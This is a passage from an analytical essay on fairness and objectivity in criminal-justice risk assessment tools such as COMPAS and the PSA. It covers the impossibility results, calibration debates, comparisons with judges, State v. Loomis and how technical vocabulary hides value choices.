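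A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. In a calibrated instrument, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

*p* = (1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y*

If *x* is 20% and *y* is 60%, the base rate must be one third. Two groups with different base rates therefore can't both have those averages. The same is true of any other pair except *x* = 0% and *y* = 100%, which would require an instrument that never made a mistake.

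The exceptions offer little practical help. Nobody can predict rearrest perfectly, and equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everybody the same score is one way to meet them, but that score would be useless. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The theorem covers a judge's estimates as well as a formula's, so replacing COMPAS with a judge would not avoid the conflict.

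The statistics are still factual despite these results, and Northpointe and ProPublica could agree on every number in the Broward table. But people would have to agree on what to compare before they could use those numbers to establish whether COMPAS was "unbiased". Johnson therefore treats the dispute as another version of the argument from inductive risk, about which mistakes matter most. An agency could still defend the claim that COMPAS was unbiased by showing that only one of the measures is relevant to fairness.

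### The case for calibration

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden tries to show this with an imaginary case in which nothing unfair happens. Each person receives a coin at random and goes to one of two rooms, also chosen at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and forecasts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm doesn't take the rooms into account, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

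| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" forecasts that come true | 75% | 60% |

The rooms have equal base rates, yet their error rates differ because Room B has more coins that are close to even. Hedden lists eleven proposed statistical tests of fairness, and this algorithm can fail all of them except calibration within groups. If the algorithm is fair, as it seems to be, then failing the other ten does not prove that an algorithm is unfair. One of the ten is predictive parity, so the argument undermines Northpointe's test as well as ProPublica's.

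*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The worked example gives a reason to agree. If police arrested another 667 harmless people from the group with the 50% base rate, and the instrument gave them all low scores, the group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 17%, matching the other group's. But the 200 harmless people with high scores would be no better off, and the police would have arrested 667 more harmless people.

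Passing the calibration test does not guarantee fairness either. A formula that gave every Black defendant in Broward County a risk of 51% and every white defendant a risk of 39% would be perfectly calibrated on ProPublica's data, even though it would judge people by race alone. Sharad Goel, a researcher who favours treating people of similar risk similarly, warns in an abstract published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Hedden also says that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that failing another test may be evidence of a fault elsewhere.

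Calibration also depends on which groups a researcher checks, and someone has to decide which ones matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Lily Hu's objection that an imperfect instrument can't be calibrated for every possible group. A score might mean the same risk for Black and white defendants but different risks for young Black men and older white women.

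Another objection is that defendants are unlike coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply to Hedden that she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that fairness may require more of a prediction about a person, because it usually comes from data about other people, whereas the label on a coin describes only that coin. This is a reasonable doubt about applying Hedden's example to COMPAS, but it does not show that every fair algorithm must have equal error rates, which is the claim he mainly argued against.

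### Fairness in the decision

Other philosophers start with what officials will do with the score. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer treatment or housing, its false positives would have been people who got help they didn't need. White defendants would then have had the stronger complaint, because COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of those who were later rearrested. The same scores can therefore seem biased against different groups, depending on how officials use them.

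Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that helps explain the disagreement: people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever group they belong to. If risk justifies detention, defendants with the same risk should have the same chance of release, which favours calibrated scores and a single cut-off. But if detention is justified only for people who will reoffend, those who won't should have the same chance of release in every group, which favours equal false positive rates.

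The first view seems more practical for bail, since no judge knows who will reoffend. But the second also has merit because, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, harmless members of the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". They suffer more from the court's uncertainty because of how others in their group behave.

The encyclopedia also describes a measure that the philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King base on equal concern for each group. They compare each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County this ratio was about 3 to 2 for Black defendants and about 3 to 4 for white defendants, a difference they consider initial evidence of unfairness. The two groups in the worked example pass the test because each has one false positive for every false negative, although their false positive rates are far apart. Hellman also treats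 unequal ratios as a warning, not proof, because base rates affect them too.

Long proposes giving equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group. If a wrongful month in jail harms members of one group more, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs or homes, that can justify a higher cut-off for them. This makes sense as a moral principle, but a court would need evidence of the harm and would still face the objection to separate cut-offs.

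Kent and colleagues met the same disagreement when they brought together police and academics to discuss these tools. They reported that the choice between conceptions of fairness can reflect underlying value judgments. The choice is hard to treat as technical because there are so many options. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues find at least six kinds of fairness, some of them incompatible with one another.

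### When the outcome is wrong

All these measures compare scores with recorded outcomes, so errors in the records can make any of them misleading. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. The problem is serious for ProPublica's main comparison, which counted almost any new arrest, including arrests for minor offences.

In the worked example, every apparent false positive in the second group could be someone who reoffended without being caught. Suppose that 500 people in each group really reoffend, and that police catch all 500 in the first group but only 300 in the second, which is why its recorded base rate is 30%. Suppose also that the instrument flags 60% of the second group's reoffenders, whether or not police catch them. It then flags 120 of the 200 whom police missed, and those 120 are all of the group's apparent false positives.

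| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged people who really reoffend | 60% | 100% |
| False positive rate in the records | 40% | 17% |
| True false positive rate | 40% | 0% |

Northpointe's test would find no bias here, although a flag means very different things in the two groups. ProPublica's test would detect a gap but understate it. Because the groups' true base rates are equal, the impossibility results would not apply to an instrument that predicted conduct. The example is extreme, and the evidence on violent arrests gives no reason to think that police across the United States treat Black and white offenders this differently. But the example shows that a developer can adjust an instrument until it passes a fairness test and still leave the real disparity in place.

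### What an adjustment costs

Developers who have settled on an outcome can measure what they give up by pursuing one kind of fairness. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020) did this in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, with a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. They used the PCRA and chose violent arrest as the outcome because it avoids some of the problems with minor arrests. They compared three types of algorithm: those that left race out, those that were "blind" to its effects, and those that had access to it.

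The choice of algorithm made almost no difference to overall accuracy, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between race and the scores ranged from zero to 0.21. Adjustments that brought the two groups' false positive rates closer together could move their predictive values further apart, and vice versa. An agency that considered only accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one algorithm over another, even though the algorithms differed in how they treated the two groups.

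Skeem and Lowenkamp found that giving an algorithm access to race could produce the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates. This can happen when an old arrest predicts violence better in one group than in the other, because a formula that ignores race has to give the arrest a single compromise weight for both. The simple model in the earlier example similarly gave men and women the same risk. But the option that does best on these measures may be the hardest to defend in court because of the constitutional objections to using race.

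To soften the conflict, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. An instrument can meet it and have equal error rates even when base rates differ and its predictions are imperfect. The impossibility results still hold, so an agency that adopted Spanning would have to explain why it gave up full calibration.

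Some instruments in use are not well calibrated. The federal prison system scores prisoners with PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Justice Department must review every year. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) reported in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* that PATTERN scores are poorly calibrated across racial groups, so Northpointe's defence of COMPAS would not work for PATTERN. Hester and Labrecque have also carried out an official review of PATTERN as consultants.

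The researchers built an alternative by adding a penalty for differences in calibration between Black and white prisoners. They also required that a more serious criminal history always raise a prisoner's score and that more participation in rehabilitation always lower it. Calibration improved, but the overall AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77. It fell by 0.01 for Black and white prisoners, by 0.02 for Hispanic prisoners, and not at all for Native American or Asian prisoners. Developers who use this method must choose how heavily to weight the penalty. A heavier weight puts more emphasis on equal calibration and less on accurate prediction.

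## Whether instruments are more objective than judges and officers

An agency can claim that its instrument is more objective than an official deciding alone without claiming that the instrument is objective. Defenders need this weaker claim most, because a court without an instrument still has to decide whom to release. Kent and colleagues argue that critics of algorithms often forget the alternative, an unaided official whose biases and mistakes are very hard to inspect. They conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none. They also adopt the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin's point that a low score can give a judge grounds to release someone when the other evidence might not be enough.

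Whether instruments are more objective than officials depends partly on what "more objective" means. Defenders may mean that instruments are more consistent, more accurate, less biased or easier to inspect, and the evidence differs for each. The answer also depends on what officials do with the score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a tool can predict well without predicting better than judges, and can predict better than judges without improving their decisions when they use it as advice.

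### Consistency

The most famous evidence that judges are inconsistent is a study by Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011), cited by Kent and colleagues, of about 1,100 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a break for food. If hunger or tiredness caused this, a prisoner's freedom depended on how early in a session the judges heard his case.

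But the cases were not heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually left until last the prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole anyway. Andreas Glöckner (2016) added that favourable rulings take longer, and showed by simulation that judges could produce part of the pattern by not starting long cases just before a break. The study is therefore weak evidence that meals affect rulings. Researchers have also found large differences between judges in the same court, so the case against judges' consistency does not depend on this study.

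Once someone has entered the facts, a formula gives the same result whichever officer uses it, but a structured checklist may not. Under the Active Risk Management System, two officers can follow the guidance correctly and still give the same man different priorities, because each decides how much weight to give a factor.

However, consistent scores do not guarantee consistent treatment. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. Two defendants with identical scores in different counties can therefore get different recommendations before a judge considers either case.

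### Accuracy

Psychologists have compared statistical rules with human judgment since the 1950s, and the rules are usually modestly more accurate. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarizes the main results. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate than clinical ones, and much more accurate in about a third of the comparisons. A review of 67 studies in 2006 found an advantage of 13% overall and 17% for predicting violence and crime.

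Kent and colleagues rely on a newer meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2025), which pools 31 studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgments. The tools again did better. Viljoen's team registered its plan in advance and accounted for the dependence between results from the same study, which earlier reviews had tended to ignore. Viljoen and colleagues had previously searched fifteen databases and found only nine systematic reviews of the question. They described the quality of the evidence behind the common view, that tools do better, as unclear.

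These studies compare tools with *unstructured* judgment, which limits what they can show about formulas. A 2012 meta-analysis of 73 samples, covering 24,827 people, found no significant difference in accuracy between actuarial instruments and structured professional judgment, in which a person makes the final rating. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from making assessors consider the right facts, rather than from taking the final judgment away from them. An agency that wants accuracy might do about as well with a good checklist and a trained officer, though it would lose some consistency. An agency that chose a formula instead could not claim that having less human judgment made it more accurate.

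The same meta-analysis found that 41% of people whom tools for predicting violence rated high risk went on to commit a violent offence. The other 59% were false positives. Of those rated low risk, 91% did not offend violently. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*, a 2023 critique, notes that a high share of false positives discredited psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison isn't exact, because that share depends on the base rate as well as the method. But a tool that is more accurate than a psychiatrist can still be wrong about most of the people a court detains. Developers' own figures also call for some caution, because a 2013 review found that studies by a tool's designers reported results about twice as good as independent studies did.

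The case for instruments is weaker for police officers than for courts. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the tools that police use to predict crime and to spot health needs. Some newer tools, built on large samples, performed better, but the researchers concluded that the evidence did not support routine use of most of the others.

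Laypeople can match the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial instrument, under favourable conditions, but this is little evidence of how judges compare with it in a busy court. In a well-known experiment, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) gave people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Broward County and asked who would be arrested again within two years. The pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Kent and colleagues say that published criticism has largely invalidated the study, which seems too harsh. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated it under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But the participants had learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. When Lin's team removed that feedback, the algorithms did clearly better, and they also did better when everyone had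 more information about each defendant.

Testing real judges is harder because the records contain no outcomes for the defendants they detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where defendants come before bail judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges detain, so the economists used the lenient judges' cases to estimate how the strict judges' detainees would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the city's algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge could not look more accurate simply by detaining more people.

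When judges overrode the algorithm, they raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which recommendations to override. The 10% who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered.

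This is probably the best evidence that an instrument can predict better than working judges. It also shows that judges differ in how well they do against the instrument, so a rule that stopped all overrides would improve the decisions of most judges in that city but worsen those of a few.

### Bias

Unaided judges are far from neutral. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used a similar method in New York City and found that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants remained after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct. In Angelova and colleagues' survey, the less accurate judges said they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when they set bail. Even so, an instrument that ignored race and predicted better than these judges would not necessarily be less biased.

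That doesn't follow if the instrument's accuracy is measured by arrests. In the earlier example, two groups reoffend equally often, but police catch twice as many of the reoffenders in one. A judge who treated the groups alike would predict new arrests no better than chance. A formula fitted to the arrest records would do somewhat better because it had learned which group police arrest more often, even though the judge's equal treatment was fair.

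Real judges may have the opposite fault and be harsher on the heavily policed group than even the arrest records would suggest. An accuracy test on arrests can't distinguish a fair judge from one who is bad at predicting. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that depends less on police. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis using only missed court dates, which courts record themselves, and got similar results, so their finding about accuracy does not depend on arrests alone. To show that the algorithm was less biased, they would still need evidence about how it treats people of different races who behave the same way.

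### Ease of inspection

Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that even a biased formula may be easier to examine than a biased judge. A judge's reasons are hard to recover, and the judge may not know all of them. The developers of an algorithm have to specify which outcome it predicts and which facts it uses, and an investigator can run the formula again with one fact changed. Having to specify these things also exposes trade-offs between values. Kleinberg and his co-authors add that none of this happens automatically, so the law has to require it.

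Kentucky's old bail instrument illustrates the argument that instruments are easier to scrutinise than judges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that from March 2011 to July 2013 a defendant got seven points for having another case pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and only one for earlier felony convictions. Anyone who reads this list can see that past misdemeanours counted for twice as much as past felonies, which are more serious, and can ask the state why. There may be a good statistical reason. But a judge could apply the same weights for a whole career without anyone, including the judge, noticing.

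Only formulas that people can see have this advantage. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) contrasts simple public formulas with judges, whom it calls "black boxes", and notes that most criminal justice tools are already transparent. It recommends that courts use only transparent tools. That would rule out COMPAS, whose maker keeps the source code as a trade secret. Even when a formula is public, judges may not see how it scored a defendant. Kentucky told its judges whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk but not how many points he had, so a judge could not tell from the label whether a pending case or an unverified address had put him in that category.

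Of the four comparative claims, this one depends least on arrest records. Even if a formula was fitted to biased data, its developer can disclose every weight, and critics can use the weights to show the effects of the bias. But the formula is only part of the decision process.

### Where the discretion goes

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) argues that instruments mostly move officials' discretion to four other tasks: defining the risk, entering the data, setting the thresholds and responding to the score. His examples show how much officials can still change once an instrument is in use.

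Data entry is the least visible of the four. In 2016 a New York parole board denied a prisoner parole after a rehabilitation coordinator answered "yes" when asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", although he had not broken a prison rule in ten years. Green also cites a study of practitioners who knew how their answers would affect the score and chose them accordingly. They played down risk factors for people from minorities who had committed minor offences, and interpreted the facts about sexual and violent offenders in ways that produced high scores. Some of these choices may have been merciful or wise, but they meant that the score the judge received was partly the practitioner's own opinion.

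Officials can also change an instrument's thresholds. In New Jersey, police rearrested several defendants whom courts had released on gun charges, and the Attorney General's office then pressed the courts to change the instrument. The revised instrument recommended detention for everyone arrested on those charges, whatever their predicted risk, though the public could still call it a risk assessment.

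A defender can answer that moving discretion is sometimes an improvement. New Jersey's change was a written rule that critics could find and attack. If forty judges had each quietly become stricter about guns, critics would have had nothing to point to. This reply works well for thresholds but poorly for data entry, where a "yes" leaves little trace of the reasoning behind it. Fieldwork by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in an urban police department and a criminal court, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes, supports Green on this point. Many staff resisted the tools, and where the tools took hold, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organization.

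Green goes further and argues that risk assessments are not guaranteed to reduce imprisonment and may make it look more legitimate. He judges reforms by whether they help to replace prisons altogether. Many readers will not share that standard, but his point about discretion doesn't depend on it.

### Judges with scores in front of them

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the number of people jailed before trial. The simulation replaced judges with the algorithm, which courts almost never do. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores they were free to ignore.

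Virginia wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to make room for violent offenders with longer sentences. Its sentencing commission built an instrument to predict a new felony conviction within three years, and set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring 25% fell below it. From July 2002, judges received a worksheet with a box ticked to recommend an alternative punishment for anyone under the cut-off.

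Judges did respond to the recommendation, as Stevenson and Doleac found by comparing otherwise similar people just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the instrument recommended for diversion. To find the overall effect, the economists compared how sentencing changed after 2002 for eligible and ineligible defendants. Judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, and total imprisonment stayed the same. The economists found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

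Part of the explanation is that judges had aims besides prediction. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. The table shows how the instrument changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and what the change would have been if judges had always followed it.

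| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | As judges used the instrument | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

A researcher who measured only accuracy would count much of this leniency as error. The judges may have predicted correctly that a nineteen-year-old would probably offend again and still have thought a long sentence unjust. Comparing judges with a formula on accuracy alone assumes that judges base their decisions only on predicted risk. That assumption is unreasonable for sentencing, though it is reasonable for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct.

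Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of the instrument on the gap between Black and white defendants, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. In the courts that relied most on the instrument, the gap widened. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more likely to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. Judges therefore remained biased when using the instrument, and their discretion did not offset the difference in scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for the young.

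A 2011 change in Kentucky's bail law helps separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of official advice. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level when, in June of that year, a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The method for calculating risk did not change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the control group. Bail without money rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. After allowing for the possibility that some judges had not looked at the risk levels until the law required it, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off for the recommendation.

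The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, so better information can't explain the change. Albright argues that it happened because the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the official advice can share the responsibility with the legislature. Stevenson and Doleac suspect something similar happened with sex offenders in Virginia, whose average sentences fell even though the state had designed its instrument for them only to permit longer sentences.

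Kentucky's cut-off was also a political decision. The legislature recommended leniency for every score below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching what judges were already doing would have been 4. Many judges declined the advice. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, and that it actually rose by 4. (Albright's larger figure is for judges' first bail decisions, so the two are not directly comparable.)

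*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first randomized trial of such an instrument, in which researchers gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in others. It made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A meta-analysis by Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (2019), found only weak evidence that adopting such tools reduces detention, and no clear answer about racial disparities.

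A newer trial in four Utah counties found a somewhat larger response from judges. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases, and the judge saw the PSA in about half of them. The instrument recommended release without cash bail in roughly two thirds of cases. In those cases, judges ordered release without cash bail 20% of the time when they had not seen the recommendation and 28% of the time when they had, so they still usually required cash bail.

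The judges may have had reasons for requiring cash bail. Among defendants for whom the instrument would have recommended release, but whose judges had not seen its recommendation, 14.0% of those who had to post bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without cash bail. Judges may have noticed a danger that the instrument missed, or cash bail may itself have led to more arrests, for example by causing people to lose their jobs. Imai and colleagues warn that the raw figures are not enough to settle this.

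Utah's judges also made these decisions without meeting the people arrested. They worked from the charges, any criminal record they chose to look up, and a paragraph or two explaining the arrest, almost always written by the arresting officer. Much of their information beyond the score therefore came from the police, as did the arrest records used to calculate the score.

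## How the word "objective" hides choices and what disclosure can undo

By the time a score reaches a judge, other people have decided what to predict, whose records to use and where high risk begins. If an agency calls the score objective, a defendant may conclude that he can dispute nothing except whether a clerk entered his age correctly. This is concealment, and it has three conditions:

1. Somebody made a choice that the evidence did not settle.
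2. The choice reaches other people looking like a finding.
3. They are therefore less likely to contest it.

A choice is concealed when it looks like a finding, and this can happen without secrecy, even on a public website. Concealment also differs from technical difficulty, because a formula that few people can follow may come with a plain note explaining who chose the cut-off and why. It does not require a lie either, since a statistician who reports that a man "is high risk" may sincerely believe that this is a fact about him.

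### A published formula and a secret one

The Public Safety Assessment is a good test of the definition because its formula is public. By 2016 the Arnold foundation had put it on its website, and Eaglin cites it from there. The scale for a new arrest before trial works like this:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 3 |
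| An earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| An earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| An earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

The total, which can't exceed 13 points, then becomes a score from one to six. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and no record has five points, which gives him a score of four. If police had arrested him a day after his 23rd birthday, he would have had three points and a score of three. The unproven pending charge adds as many points as an earlier felony conviction and an earlier prison sentence together.

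These weights may well fit the data, but the developers still chose to count unproved charges, to draw the line for youth between 22 and 23, and to treat an arrest as a failure. They also named the scale "new criminal activity", although it predicts new arrests. A judge who sees only that name and a score of four is given a forecast of arrest labeled as a forecast of crime. The formula can therefore meet the first two conditions of concealment even though anyone who looks it up can see these choices. Whether it meets the third depends on how people react.

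A company could keep its formula secret but print its values on the first page of every report. It could explain there that the instrument counts arrests and not convictions, that it leaves out neighbourhood because the company thinks using it would be unfair, and that the company considers a missed violent offence five times as bad as a false positive. By the earlier formula, that ratio implies a cut-off of about 17%. A defendant could then tell the judge that the ratio is too high, even though he couldn't check the company's arithmetic.

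That instrument is secret, but those three choices are public. The secrecy still prevents anyone outside the company from checking whether the formula follows the stated values or seeing what other choices it contains. Publishing a formula and announcing the values behind it therefore solve different problems, and an agency can't claim credit for both if it has done only one.

### State v. Loomis

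Trade secrecy makes concealment easier because people can't contest a choice they don't know about. Eaglin recounts that in 2015 the journalism professor Nicholas Diakopoulos spent a semester asking state agencies for documents, contracts and code behind their risk tools. Nine states refused because a private company owned the information. Kentucky refused because of its contract with a non-profit organisation.

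Eric Loomis challenged this kind of secrecy in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and his sentencing report included COMPAS scores. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not check the scores' accuracy, because Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the facts.

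In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he had seen his scores and could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, one of which recorded twelve earlier arrests. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

Letting defendants check the data behind their scores protects them from clerical errors, but it doesn't let them challenge how the developer chose to weigh that data. Loomis could check whether he had twelve arrests, but he could not find out how much they had raised his score or argue that they should have counted for less.

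The secrecy extended to how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it used the same formula for everyone and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account, and the judges did not settle the question. They still concluded that COMPAS's use of gender "promotes accuracy", partly because men reoffend more often than women. That difference is a reason to take sex into account in some way, but it doesn't show that Northpointe's way was a good one.

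The judges did limit how courts may use the score. A court may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. But a court may use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to separate in practice from using it to decide whom to imprison. If a judge diverts one of two otherwise similar men because of his low score, the other goes to prison partly because of his high one.

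Every report containing a COMPAS score must include written warnings to the sentencing judge that Northpointe has kept the weights secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that researchers have questioned in some studies whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Two further warnings are that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

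These warnings are more candid than most agencies' descriptions of their instruments, and they should make it harder to present a score as beyond dispute. But they mostly concern accuracy. They omit that a "high" score means the top three tenths of a comparison group, and they do not address whether an arrest should count as a failure. A judge who reads that the score may be too high for minority defendants still cannot tell how much to lower it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said it was in no position to evaluate the research on COMPAS, yet it left trial judges, who have less time, to decide how much weight the scores deserved.

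### Vocabulary, vendors and blame

Technical words can make a choice look like a finding even when nobody conceals the choice. "Validated" is probably the most useful of these words to an agency. Laws in Ohio and Louisiana, for example, refer to "validated" risk tools. A validation study can show that scores predict the recorded outcome without showing that the state chose the right outcome to predict. Eaglin argues that because buyers treat these studies as the main sign of quality, developers have little reason to explain where their data came from. A developer who does explain may lose business to a competitor who points out the data's weaknesses.

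Choices are also harder to recognize when the people who make them are not the ones voters hold responsible. Several American legislatures require or encourage judges to consider risk tools without specifying which one, and in some states the courts use whatever the corrections department already has. Wisconsin's corrections department selected COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers, and the tool later spread to sentencing, which has different aims. A legislator can claim to have asked only for evidence, the department to have bought a tool for supervision, and the judge to have read a report. All three claims may be true, yet nobody has publicly defended using the tool's definition of risk in sentencing.

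This arrangement can protect officials from blame, as Albright thinks Kentucky's bail recommendations did. The protection probably helped many defendants there. But it also made it harder to know whom to criticize, since a judge could point to the recommendation and the legislature could point to the judge's freedom to ignore it.

### Whether people object less

Experiments give mixed support to the idea that people defer to numbers. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman and colleagues found that participants were less outraged when a company's algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did, and less likely to consider the company legally liable. Among more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who said they knew more about artificial intelligence were less outraged by the algorithm.

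Bigman and colleagues had predicted this result because people do not think a machine is motivated by prejudice. Another of their studies supports this explanation: participants were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm if they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it. People seem to object more readily when they can see who made the choice, which is a reason to disclose who designed an instrument and why they designed it that way.

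A newer preregistered experiment on public services, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), found no such leniency among 2,483 people surveyed in the Netherlands. Respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. They assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when it came from outside. An agency might therefore attract less blame if it buys its instrument from a company.

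The two results do not necessarily conflict, because one team asked about outrage at companies and the other about the responsibility of public bodies. The Dutch public may also have been unusually alert, since algorithms had contributed to a national scandal over childcare benefits. Concealment makes people less likely to look for discrimination, and neither experiment tests this directly, because the participants already knew that discrimination had occurred. A direct test would give two groups the same score, call it objective for one group and list the developers' choices for the other, then compare how many people in each group wanted to appeal.

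The best evidence against automatic deference comes from judges. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about the state's sentencing instrument, which courts began using in July 2020. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case where it had changed what they did. Others called it "useless" or "a waste of time". One judge could not believe that the county used such an instrument and telephoned a supervisor during the interview.

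Only 17% of the 86 judges Pruss contacted agreed to talk, but those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues. The state sentencing commission's own figures are consistent with the interviews. The instrument recommends that judges seek more information about certain defendants, usually by ordering a background report, but judges ordered these reports at the same rate before and after it was introduced.

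These judges did not defer to the instrument, but most ignored it because it gave them nothing they wanted, which is different from contesting its values. Nearly all of them misunderstood it in some way. About half also worried that a formula would leave out a defendant's humanity, and some raised concerns about racial bias. Yet one judge who had worried about bias apparently still found the scientific label persuasive, calling risk assessment "science, so we need to use it".

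The public had contested the instrument much more directly. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 testimonies, most of them hostile. Critics argued that arrest was a poor measure of crime and reflected racial profiling, and the commission changed the predicted outcome from rearrest to reconviction. It also stopped showing judges the score. The final version prints "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone else.

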